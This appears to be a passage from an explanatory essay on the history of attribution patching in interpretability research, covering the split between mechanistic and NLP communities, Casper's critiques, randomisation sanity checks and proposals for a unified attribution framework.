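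### What changed with the new setting

The same formula can measure something different when the baseline changes. Suppose a head's output is 5 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, and the slope of the logit difference with respect to that output is 2. The head scores $5 \times 2 = 10$ with a baseline of zero, but only $(5 - 4) \times 2 = 2$ with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. The remaining 8 comes from output that the head produces on both prompts, perhaps because the model needs a name in either case. Nanda suspected that the variant without a corrupted prompt picked up such heads on the indirect-object task.

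There is a good argument that attribution patching is more than a saliency map for hidden layers. Its baseline is a matched prompt, which isolates one difference that the researcher has chosen, whereas a black image baseline is an arbitrary stand-in for "no information". Its scores also estimate the result of an experiment that the researcher can run.

None of these advantages was entirely new, though. Matched prompts came from research on language models outside the mechanistic community, and Molchanov and colleagues had compared gradient estimates with real removals in 2016. Explainable AI also had its own form of intervention, called occlusion. Attribution patching is more fairly described as a new combination of these older methods, suited to circuits, than as the product of a separate tradition.

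### Who read whom

The split that Saphra and Wiegreffe document is mostly between mechanistic interpretability and a third group, rather than between mechanistic interpretability and saliency-map research. The third group was researchers in natural language processing (NLP) who had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016. They sometimes borrowed saliency methods from computer vision but mainly studied attention patterns, individual neurons and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from activations. Their main workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018.

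The mechanistic community came to language models from computer vision and AI safety, largely without contact with this group. Until mid-2023 it shared most of its results on blogs, online forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed academic publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed, and when they came across its papers, they complained that it was reinventing their tools. For example, Nanda's 2022 guide to the field traced activation patching to a paper from that year, although two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

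According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the mechanistic side replied that its detailed explanations offered deeper insight than existing work. That may justify a new research programme, but it does not justify failing to cite the existing work.

Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, made a similar complaint about the safety community in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023). Casper reports hearing senior people advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. A survey Casper had co-written contained 21 subsections on interpretability methods. Only one was about circuits, and only four included a significant share of work by the safety community.

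Casper's main example of renaming is neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Machine-learning researchers had studied this problem since at least 2012 as "entanglement", but the safety community called it "polysemanticity" and "superposition". One reader replied that "reinventing" was far too strong for some of the other examples, such as the similarity between explaining a network and writing a program to match it. Casper's examples don't include gradient attribution, and Nanda cited integrated gradients, so the case that the safety community rediscovered gradient attribution is weaker than for some other methods.

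The safety community had not given up attribution over inputs either. Casper's companion post, *EIS IV: A Spotlight on Feature Attribution/Saliency* (2023), mentions a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues at the safety organisation Redwood Research. They helped people find inputs that fooled a text classifier by showing them which words influenced it most. Casper considered this the only known case in which attribution had taught researchers something truly new about a model.

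The two communities have since mixed a good deal. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, publicly criticised another group in 2023 for ignoring about five years of relevant work. He then co-wrote the papers that introduced EAP-IG and sparse feature circuits, and helped run the 2025 circuit-discovery competition at BlackboxNLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that NLP researchers began calling their own work "mechanistic", partly because the label attracted students and funding. They also observe that the mechanistic community had dropped its early aim of distinguishing itself from saliency methods once it adopted attribution patching.

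### When the randomisation tests returned

Casper was citing the 2018 sanity checks by February 2023, but as evidence against saliency maps. To add to that evidence, Casper tested 16 attribution methods on deliberately sabotaged image classifiers. A small trigger pattern in the image determined the classifier's answer, so a good attribution should have highlighted the trigger. Most methods usually came closer to the correct map than an edge detector did, but all except occlusion almost always did worse than a blank image.

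The blank image is a harder baseline to beat than it sounds. If the trigger covers 5% of the picture, a blank map has an average error of 0.05 per pixel. A map that scores the trigger at 1 and everything else at 0.1 has an average error of 0.095, even though a viewer would see the trigger at once. Casper concedes that a map can do worse than the blank image and still be informative. The result is better evidence that the methods spread their scores widely than that they ignore the trigger.

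Casper also objected that attribution only identifies which features mattered in individual inputs, so researchers can't learn much from it about how a model will behave on very different inputs. Attribution graphs have the same limitation.

Mechanistic researchers had some reason not to run the 2018 tests on attribution patching. They can already check its estimates against real patches, which is a stricter test than checking whether the estimates depend on the model. Randomising the weights wouldn't make the gradient estimate any more or less valid, because components in a random network also have effects that a researcher can estimate and measure. The randomised baseline becomes useful when someone goes on to claim that a circuit or latent represents something the model has learned.

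NLP researchers found in 2018 and 2019 that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and they responded with better baselines and simpler probes. In 2023, Casper pointed out a related danger for circuits. Other researchers had taken a network with random weights and gotten it to do a task only by removing connections. A search for a subnetwork can therefore create an ability instead of finding one, so the subnetwork's success at the task doesn't prove that the full network works the same way.

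Bricken and colleagues used a model with shuffled weights as a control later in 2023. The clearest early case of mechanistic researchers treating the 2018 tests themselves as a standard came in 2025, when Heap and colleagues applied the parameter test to sparse autoencoders. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues also reused the original paper's title. By then the tests were about seven years old. The delay is hard to explain by ignorance alone, because Olah knew the criticisms of saliency maps well and Justin Gilmer, the acting editor of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, later co-wrote the sanity checks. More likely, researchers saw the tests as a verdict on pixel maps, which they no longer used, rather than a procedure that applied to their own methods.

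### Proposals for a common framework

Zhang, Han and colleagues argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the fields should treat attribution as one subject. They compare methods for scoring input features, training examples and model components, and group the methods for each by whether they use perturbation, gradients or linear approximation. Their scheme puts gradient times input and attribution patching together as first-order gradient methods, the former for input features and the latter for model components. It also groups occlusion with activation patching, as direct perturbation.

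The classification is useful but rough. Zhang and colleagues place edge attribution patching among the first-order methods but list Nanda's version for connections with integrated gradients, as a path method, even though Nanda's version and edge attribution patching use essentially the same formula. The "path" in Nanda's version is a route from one component to another, while integrated gradients follow a line between two values of the input. Zhang and colleagues admit that "path" has several meanings, but the shared word makes Nanda's version and integrated gradients look more alike than they are.

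A deeper unification exists only for input features. Earlier work showed that eight methods, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, all fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. They differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure the error of the fit. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that scores for components might have a similar description.

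An opposing view is that the fields have gained from developing separately. Scores for input features are naturally compared with models that are interpretable by design, while scores for components are compared with pruning. Researchers who use one formula for both purposes still need different evidence for each, and a shared framework could hide this if people took it to mean that passing a test in one field counts as evidence in the other.

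The practical argument for a common framework is that gaps in one field's list of methods can suggest what to try next. Zhang and colleagues noticed that researchers had used second derivatives to score input features and training examples, but not components. In 2026, Zhang and Wang filled that gap with a curvature correction for attribution patching.
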